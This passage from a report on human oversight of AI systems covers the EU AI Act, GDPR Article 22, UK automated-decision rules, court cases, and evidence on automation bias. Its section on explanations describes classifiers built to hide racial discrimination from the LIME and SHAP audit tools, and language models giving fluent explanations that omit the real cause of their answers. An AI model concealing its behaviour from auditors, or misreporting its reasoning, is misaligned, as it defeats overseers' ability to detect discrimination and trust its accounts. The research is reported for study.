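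Even a good statement may not reach the recruiter. Article 13 requires the firm to inform the deployer, so the instructions may go to the chain's legal department while she gets a half-hour video about AI in general. Article 26 doesn't expressly require the chain to pass them on, but if it didn't, it would struggle to show that she was competent and trained. The chain might also replace CVs with an online form that asks only about an applicant's current job. Career breaks would then be missing from the data, and no flag would ever appear. The chain would be responsible for this, because Article 26 requires it to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

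Instructions also depend on what the firm tested. If it never looked at applicants with foreign degrees, it may have no limitation to report, and the recruiter may assume there is none. Suppose she notices after three months that hardly any applicants with foreign degrees reach the shortlist. Article 26 requires the chain to monitor the program and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, so someone should be able to check whether she is right. If the chain then has reason to believe that the program presents a risk, such as one to fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the program's use.

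### When the overseer fails anyway

Suppose the program rejects a well-qualified woman who took two years off to care for her father, and the recruiter lets the rejection stand. The recruiter's reason for doing so determines who has broken the law.

If the firm knew about the problem with career breaks and left it out of the instructions, it has breached Article 13. If the instructions described the problem but the chain never trained the recruiter, the chain has breached Article 26. The chain is probably also in breach if it trained her well but expected her to clear 1,000 applicants in an afternoon, since "necessary support" ought to include enough time.

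The hardest case is when everyone has done what the Act requires. The instructions were clear, the recruiter passed the course and had enough time, and she still trusted the score because it had been right all morning. She knew about automation bias, which is all that point (b) requires. It is hard to find a breach by the firm or the chain, and the Act imposes no duty on her personally. The Act also does not regulate compensation, so the applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

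In their 2025 analysis of the legal role of automation bias in the Act, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design of the system and the context of use as causes of the bias. They question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. Their argument is persuasive in the recruiter's case. Showing her a large red "reject" before she has opened the CV makes it easier for her to agree, and so does measuring her by the number of files she closes. A rule about what she knows addresses neither the screen nor the chain's way of measuring her work. A regulator might still challenge the screen under paragraph 1, by arguing that nobody can effectively oversee a program that presents its results this way.

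AESIA's guide is harsher, stating that final responsibility for a prediction or decision is "inherent to the people who interact with" the system. Nothing in Article 14 supports this as a statement of law. This position would also hold the recruiter responsible for a screen she did not design and a workload she did not set.

### Standards and guidance

Providers would rather follow a technical standard than argue over the meaning of "properly". Under the Act, a system that complies with a *harmonised standard* (one drawn up by European standards bodies at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard for oversight was to be prEN 18229-1. AESIA's guide of December 2025 still describes it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of part 1 that the European standards organisations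 put out for comment in May, covers only logging.

The German standards institute, DIN, published a separate draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It lists awareness of automation bias and testing for it separately, so the standard may go beyond the awareness in point (b). It also has an entry for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For biometric systems, the draft includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other. While the standard remains a draft, following it does not give a provider the legal presumption. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been preparing general guidance on oversight, *Guidance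 for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's recent draft guidelines cover other parts of the Act, namely the classification of high-risk systems and the transparency duties in Article 50, which are separate from those in Article 13. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply with the new AI literacy duty.

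AESIA's guide is more concrete, though it is not binding and the agency plans to update it after the Omnibus. It recommends that providers adapt the language of their explanations to each group of users. In its example of a program that awards social aid, officials learn how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families receive similar treatment, while a rejected family learns under what conditions it would have qualified. The agency also recommends addressing automation bias with a "forced error mode" that tests users' judgement and possible overconfidence. In the supermarket chain, for example, the program might occasionally reject an invented applicant who is obviously strong, to test whether the recruiter objects.

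AESIA also recommends that training end with an assessment of whether people have absorbed it. This is the most useful recommendation in the guide because it concerns what the overseer has learned, not only what the provider has made available. Elsewhere the agency overstates what the Act requires. For example, it says that overseers must understand capabilities and limitations "in detail", which is closer to "fully", the word lawmakers rejected.

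### Checklists and experiments

Checking whether a recruiter properly understands a program is much harder than checking whether it has a stop button. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to do it. An auditor could use a checklist based on Article 14, with items such as whether the overseer has been adequately trained or made aware of her tendency to trust the system too much. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately.

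Checklists take little effort, but their items measure what the organisation did for the overseer, so the chain could satisfy every item even if its recruiter learned nothing from the course. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can always justify what it did in hindsight.

Experiments measure what matters, which is whether the overseer catches errors, but they take far more work. Suppose the chain plants 20 wrong rejections among the recruiter's files and she catches 14. Her success rate is 70 per cent, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 200 planted errors and 140 catches, the range narrows to roughly 63 to 76 per cent, but she would spend days reviewing invented applicants. The chain must also count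 how often she overturns correct rejections, because otherwise she could get a perfect result by objecting to everything. The result may not carry over to another recruiter or another kind of job, and it is unclear whether the chain has to repeat the test after each software update.

Even a precise result would not show whether the chain complies, because the Act does not say how many errors an overseer has to catch. Two examiners might also disagree about which rejections the recruiter should have stopped, because, as Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

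They suggest combining the methods, with an experiment where the checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist usually does give a clear result, and an auditor who finds the recruiter's name on the course attendance list has no reason to order an experiment. It would make more sense to base the choice on the stakes, and to require at least a small test with planted errors wherever a missed error could deprive someone of a job or a loan, or harm their health.

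## When a reviewer must understand a particular decision

A recruiter who knows that a program underrates people with career breaks still has to decide about the applicant in front of her, who may have taken a career break and also be unsuitable for the job. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this decision only by requiring that she be able to interpret the program's output. Data protection law addressed it earlier. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from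 assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated means.

Organisations may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

If a human takes part before a decision is made, the decision may not be solely automated, in which case Article 22 does not apply. If nobody takes part, someone may have to review the decision afterwards if the person it affects objects. Article 22 does not specify what the human must understand in either case.

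### What counts as taking part

The EU's data protection authorities filled part of this gap with guidelines in 2017, which they revised in 2018. They say an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the program produces. Human involvement must be meaningful, which means that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider all the relevant data. The authorities expect much the same of someone who reviews a decision after an objection. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes the guidelines as requiring this reviewer to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess the data thoroughly.

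Only one of these conditions, "competence", concerns understanding, and it could mean competence in lending rather than in software. An experienced loan officer who knows nothing about machine learning can still assess an applicant's income and debts.

In 2019 the ICO added a test based on what reviewers do. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because careful reviewers will also routinely agree with a system that is usually right. If a program is wrong about one refusal in a hundred, a careful officer reviewing a hundred refusals will confirm about 99, and a careless one will confirm all 100. To tell the two apart, an inspector has to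 find out what each officer looked at, or plant some wrong refusals among their files.

Regulators have an easier task when there is no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 825 million euros because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reported that no human reviewed the deactivations. Uber has appealed. If Uber had paid a few people to confirm each deactivation, the authority would have had to examine what those people knew and did.

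### Deciding afresh, checking the result and following the reasons

Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan because her score is 580 and the minimum is 600, and she asks for a human to look again. The reviewer can go about this in several ways, which require different knowledge:

- She can *decide afresh*. She puts the score aside, reads the payslips and bank statements, and decides as she would if the bank had no program. She has to understand lending, but not the program.
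- She can *check the result* against evidence. If the score reflects a default on an earlier loan, she can find out whether the default belongs to this applicant or to someone with the same name. This takes output understanding, because she has to know what the score means before she can look for facts that contradict it.
- She can *follow the reasons*. She learns that two late payments lowered the score, and asks whether they really happened and whether they should count against someone who was in hospital at the time. This takes reason understanding.

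Deciding afresh takes as long as it would without the program, and it helps the applicant only if the reviewer is good at the task. A reviewer who has already seen the 580 may also find it hard to ignore. Checking works well when the result is a statement of fact, such as that two photographs show the same man, but less well when it is a prediction, since nothing in the file can prove that the applicant will repay. Following the reasons works only if somebody supplies the true ones.

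### Airline passengers and self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) came closest to requiring reasons in a case about airline booking data. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send this data to a national unit, where a program compares each booking with databases and with criteria fixed in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If the program finds a match, an official must review the case individually before the unit passes the name on to the police or another authority. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

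The review matters because the programs' matches are usually wrong. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU cited European Commission figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found at least five in six of the people identified to be false matches. The Court upheld the directive but concluded that the system's suitability essentially depends on this human check working properly. It also told the authorities to give preference, where applicable, to the reviewer's result over the program's.

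The Court then held that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. Its first reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. It added that AI is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That could make the individual review pointless and leave passengers unable to challenge a discriminatory result in court.

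Under the judgment, the official has to check both whether the match concerns someone who may really be involved in such crimes and whether the processing discriminated. Suppose a program flags a nurse who bought a one-way ticket in cash two hours before departure. The official may discover that her father has just died abroad, and clear her. To do this he needs evidence about the nurse, and the program's reasons only help him see where to look. But if her request for a halal meal triggered the match, he can recognise the discrimination only if he knows that the request was the trigger.

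A statistician could sometimes find such a pattern by comparing how often the program flags different groups, without knowing the reason for any single match. That comparison would be difficult here because the directive forbids the units from processing data that reveals passengers' religion. It also would not show whether the program had discriminated against the nurse herself. The Court's argument from opacity is therefore stronger for this system than for one that an auditor could test freely.

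How far the ban extends is less clear. A model that learned its criteria from old bookings but no longer changes might fall outside it, because the Court described systems that modify themselves. But that model's matches may also be impossible to explain, and an official reviewing them would have the same problem.

The authorities must also ensure that the passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court, though they need not show her the criteria at that stage. If she sues, the judges must be able to examine them.

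### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

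The CJEU rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one, because it generally does not have the information. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, so a person does not have to invoke the article to be protected by it.

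Whether the bank's loan officer made the decision therefore depends on how much the score determines the outcome, not on his presence at the end of the process. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the holding rests on the German court's factual finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The same score might therefore be a decision at one bank and only a piece of evidence at another, where officers often lend to people with low scores because of their savings. SCHUFA may have little means of knowing which kind of bank it is dealing with.

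The judgment gives banks a reason to have their officers make a fresh decision, or at least weigh the score against other evidence. But as with the ICO's test, a high rate of agreement with the score does not show whether officers do either.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, however, that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR entitles people to request when a decision about them is automated. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the agency had to do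 in practice.

According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might write that she would have passed if she had lived at her present address for two years instead of six months. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the customer could not make sense of either. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much CK may see.

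The word "actually" matters because the result Dun & Bradstreet had given CK did not seem to match the one that led to the refusal. According to Mondaq, the explanation must cover any such discrepancy, so a plausible general account of how credit scores work would not be enough.

The judgment entitles the customer, CK, to reasons. It doesn't give the employee who reviews her case the same right, though in practice he may need the reasons too. Once CK knows that a recent move counted against her, she can object that she moved because of a fire. To defend or correct the score, the employee has to know how much the move affected it. If he decides afresh, he only has to judge whether someone who moved because of a fire is likely to pay her phone bill.

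### Explaining a decision that a human made

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a similar right against the deployer. It covers a decision based on the output of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so Article 86 also covers a rejection by a recruiter who has read the program's ranking. The article applies only where no other EU law provides such a right.

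How much the recruiter needs to know about the program depends on how much she relied on it. If she rejected an applicant because the job requires a driving licence and he has none, she can tell him so, and add that the program ranked him 400th, without knowing why. If she rejected him because he was 400th, the ranking is the main element of her decision, and an explanation that gives only his rank is hardly meaningful. A deployer that cannot find out why the program ranked applicants as it did can still comply by making sure that its staff base their decisions on their own reasons.

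### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally make significant decisions solely by automated means if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as data on health. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

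The Act puts the European regulators' test into statute. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. The intelligence services have a much weaker test. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The man at the fire button would meet this test, and so would an official who never used that opportunity.

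The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 comes closest of all these rules to a general comprehension requirement for reviewers. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO advises that a reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, take into account the data and factors behind it, and be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". Such a reviewer must be involved in every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, since most people would then receive a decision that nobody had looked at.

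"Logic" could mean how the system generally works or why it produced a particular result. The manager needs to understand neither in the ICO's own example, where a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager can check the recorded times, because the data that triggered the flag are also the evidence for the warning. The ICO acknowledges that profiling is harder, since its complexity can prevent reviewers from fully explaining or challenging an outcome. It tells organisations to assess their profiling critically, but does not say that reviewers must be able to explain a profile to be meaningfully involved.

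Practice seems to be well behind the draft. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The guidance on AI and automated decisions is also not final, and the ICO still listed it as forthcoming in November (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). The ICO also plans a statutory code and was collecting evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November, including on how firms log what the agents do (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

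### Whether a reviewer needs the machine's reasons

| Rule | Deciding afresh | Checking the result | Following the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the regulators' guidelines | Accepted | Accepted if the reviewer considers all the relevant data | Not required of the reviewer, but the person affected can ask for them |
| Passenger data directive | Not enough, because the official must also look for discrimination in the match | Required for every match | Must be possible |
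| AI Act, Article 86 | Accepted, and the deployer explains its own grounds | Accepted, but the output may remain a main element to explain | Needed as far as the output determined the decision |
| UK Act and the ICO's draft | Accepted | Accepted, as in the lateness example | Training in the system's "logic", which may not extend to single results |

Apart from the passenger data directive, none of these rules clearly requires the reviewer to know why the system produced its result. This is mostly reasonable, because a reviewer who really decides afresh replaces the system's grounds with her own, so any bad grounds do not carry over into the new decision.

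A reviewer's fresh decision does not resolve a complaint about the ground for the original decision. Suppose a program marks down an applicant because she is pregnant, and she also lacks a required qualification. The reviewer can lawfully reject her for the missing qualification. But the applicant still has a complaint about how the employer first treated her, and the program will do the same to the next pregnant applicant. To address both problems, somebody at the employer needs to know why the program marked her down, or at least needs statistics on how it treats pregnant women.

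### Explanations that persuade without being accurate

A reviewer who asks for the reasons behind a decision may receive false ones. Many explanation tools build a simpler model that imitates the program's results, then describe that model instead of the program. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how someone could exploit the mismatch by building classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases, but not on the artificial cases that two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, use to probe a program. The tools then often attributed the decisions to harmless features.

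Language models can give fluent but false explanations of their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations gave other reasons for the answer without mentioning the pattern.

A false explanation can leave a reviewer worse off than no explanation. Suppose the bank's program refuses a man mainly because of his postcode, but the tool cites two late payments as the reason. He did make those payments late, so the reviewer confirms the refusal. Without the explanation, she might have read the whole file and noticed that he had paid on time for the past six years.

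The kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case has the advantage that the bank can test it. If the tool's explanation is that the man would have scored 640 without the late payments, the bank can remove them from a copy of his file and run the program again. If the score rises only from 580 to 585, the explanation is wrong.

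## Do informed overseers catch errors?

Nearly all the rules described so far are based on the assumption that people who understand a system will notice when it goes wrong. There is less evidence for this than the rules imply, and the people involved in the best-known military failure had never learned what their system got wrong.

### What the Patriot crews had learned

Patriot is an American air defence system that, in automatic mode, fires on incoming missiles unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

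A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, so a landing aircraft could meet them. A crew that knew this would have had a reason to wait. The inquiry thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the software would have reclassified it once its flight path changed.

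*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes how a different gap in knowledge led to the loss of the F-18. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before a battery fired. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no enemy missile to hit, its missile homed in on the F-18. The officer had the authority to prevent the launch but lacked effect understanding, because he did not foresee what his order would do.

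The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The radio system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other air defence systems. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 allied sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training.

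These figures show how a crew can know that a system is reliable and still misjudge it. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged only eleven targets, nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. The crew needs this second rate when an alarm comes up, because someone who knows only the first will believe almost every alarm.

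Hawley concludes that the army trusted the system naively and did not prepare its crews to supervise it. He had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. Training relied on rote drills, which left operators nearly as unable to handle unfamiliar situations as the software. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

This is strong evidence that ignorance is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a better-informed crew would have avoided the mistake. They would still have had one minute, no identification signal from the Tornado and poor communications with headquarters. The army later accepted that Patriot can be wrong, taught trainees to question its classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to the course. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events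 departed from the script. He blames short courses and the army's habit of reassigning operators before they become proficient. But he also doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens.

### Blame for the nearest human

An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", reasoning that he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

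The reprimand fits a pattern that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) identified in civilian accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who protects a technology's reputation by taking the blame for an accident she had little control over. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, but early newspaper reports mainly blamed human error.

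Elish's other main case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, casts more doubt on the value of training. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The standard remedy is to lower the nose. But the wings' angle to the airflow had become so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Knowing how to recover from a stall was of little use without knowing why the warning stopped and started.

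Operators are not always blamed for accidents. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the operators could not see the fault and that investigators had already found it when the story broke. In the Patriot case, too, the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry mainly criticized equipment, procedures and training.

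A comprehension requirement could make moral crumple zones more common, because an employer with a signed training certificate can easily argue that the operator should have known better.

### Twenty seconds for each target

By one account, the overseers of an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza knew quite precisely how often it was wrong. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, for *‘Lavender’* (2024), that a program of that name rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found the program right in about 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its results without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds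 on each alleged junior militant and checked only that the target was a man.

If this is accurate, the officers understood a good deal about the system, but this protected hardly anyone. They even knew some of the causes of error. Lavender could confuse a man with a militant who had the same name and nickname, or mark someone who was using a militant's old phone. Checking the target's sex catches these mistakes only when the person is a woman. The known error rate became a reason not to look further. One officer explained that even if you were unsure about a particular case, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it".

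The error rate was also less reliable than it seemed, because a sample taken at one score threshold does not give the rate at another. The officers said that the army sometimes lowered the score required for a strike, and that the program then marked more police and civil defence workers. At a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 mistakes, but a longer list drawn up at a lower threshold would probably have a higher error rate.

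The Israeli military rejects this account. IDF (2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and is never a sufficient basis for identifying a target. According to the statement, a trained analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. +972 had shared its material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), and the IDF told that newspaper that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

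Other accounts support parts of each version. The NZ Herald reported that an analyst vets the software's recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target bank. But it also reported that Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and attributes how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted.

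The military's statement mostly sets out what its procedures require, and a written duty does not refute the six officers' accounts of what happened. However, six anonymous accounts cannot establish how common the 20-second check was. Both sides seem to agree that a proper check would have required an analyst to look at evidence other than the program's own output. An analyst who knows that a tenth of the names are wrong still needs time to find out which ones.

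### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Experiments can measure how people with different knowledge respond to the same advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's. Participants practised on five images with feedback and then judged ten harder ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI program. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer.

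Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI. These are the estimated chances that someone would switch after advice from the AI:

| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (has heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
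| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who know a little about AI may therefore defer to it more than people who know nothing, which is a problem for employers who rely on a short introductory video. But the differences are modest, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little data at the top of the knowledge scale. Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because it includes people who corrected a mistake on good advice. This is the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, but it hardly tests a comprehension requirement, because participants varied only in their general background and nobody told them the conditions in which this particular adviser failed.

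In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent. The cadets knew more about AI and were more excited by it, but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than humans.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their education may be the reason, though they concede that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice. They identified 77 per cent of the practice images correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. This difference in skill probably explains only a small part of the gap in switching, because in the nine-country survey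 each additional correct practice image was associated with only about one percentage point less switching. But the cadets switched less whether the adviser was human or artificial, which looks more like general self-confidence than insight into AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could be effective against automation bias, but that the cadets' own training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

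Rejecting a machine's output can also be fatal. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

### Professionals, biased advice and better machines

Lenders and recruiters are more like the overseers described in the AI Act than survey participants are. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with a program's recommendations. Some received recommendations from a program designed to be fair, and others from an ordinary program that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either program, so their oversight did not prevent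 the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they said that they put their company's interests before fairness, and their answers showed a need for guidance on when to override the program.

This is a serious result for Article 14, but it mainly shows that overseers do not discover bias by themselves. Each recommendation may look reasonable on its own, because discrimination often shows only in the pattern across many decisions. A recruiter who knew which applicants the program marked down might have done better. But the interviews suggest that someone who knows about the bias may still follow the advice if she thinks it serves the company.

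Skill in the task itself offers only partial protection against wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the least experienced group, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent when the suggestion was right to about 20 per cent when it was wrong. In the most experienced group, it fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

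Even an overseer who catches many errors may not improve the results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, a person and a machine together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but 0.54 worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. The combination still usually beat the person working alone, so a doctor may be right that a program helped her even when the program would have done better by itself.

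The loss comes from mistaken corrections. Suppose a program decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. An officer reviews them all and catches 40 of the 100 errors, but she also overturns 60 of the 900 correct decisions. There are now 120 errors instead of 100. In general, if the program's error rate is *e*, the officer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, she reduces the number of errors only if

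*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the program errs in 10 per cent of cases (*e*) and the officer corrects 40 per cent of those errors (*c*), she adds more errors than she removes once she overturns more than 4.4 per cent of the correct decisions (*f*). If the program improves until it errs in only 1 per cent of cases, that limit falls to 0.4 per cent. This counts all errors equally. If a wrongly refused loan is much worse than a wrongly granted one, an officer who overturns only refusals may do good even if the total number of errors rises. Requiring the officer to understand the program could help her choose which cases to examine. If she knows where the errors are, she can correct more of them without overturning more correct decisions.

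Early studies of language models found that people gained little from using a model that outperformed them. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

A trial published in 2025 by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues comes closer to testing informed overseers. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice that half of the physicians received on three of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent and the group with sound advice scored 85 per cent, a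 difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The training didn't fully protect the physicians from the errors, though it may have prevented a larger drop, which the trial couldn't measure because it had no untrained group.

Today's models make fewer mistakes than those in these studies, which may make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, because a reviewer who has agreed with a program five hundred times in a row has little reason to expect the next answer to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people missed more errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

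### Error rates, explanations and training on known failures

"Informing" an overseer can mean telling her how often the system errs, explaining individual outputs, or teaching her where the system fails. In experiments, these three approaches have produced rather different results.

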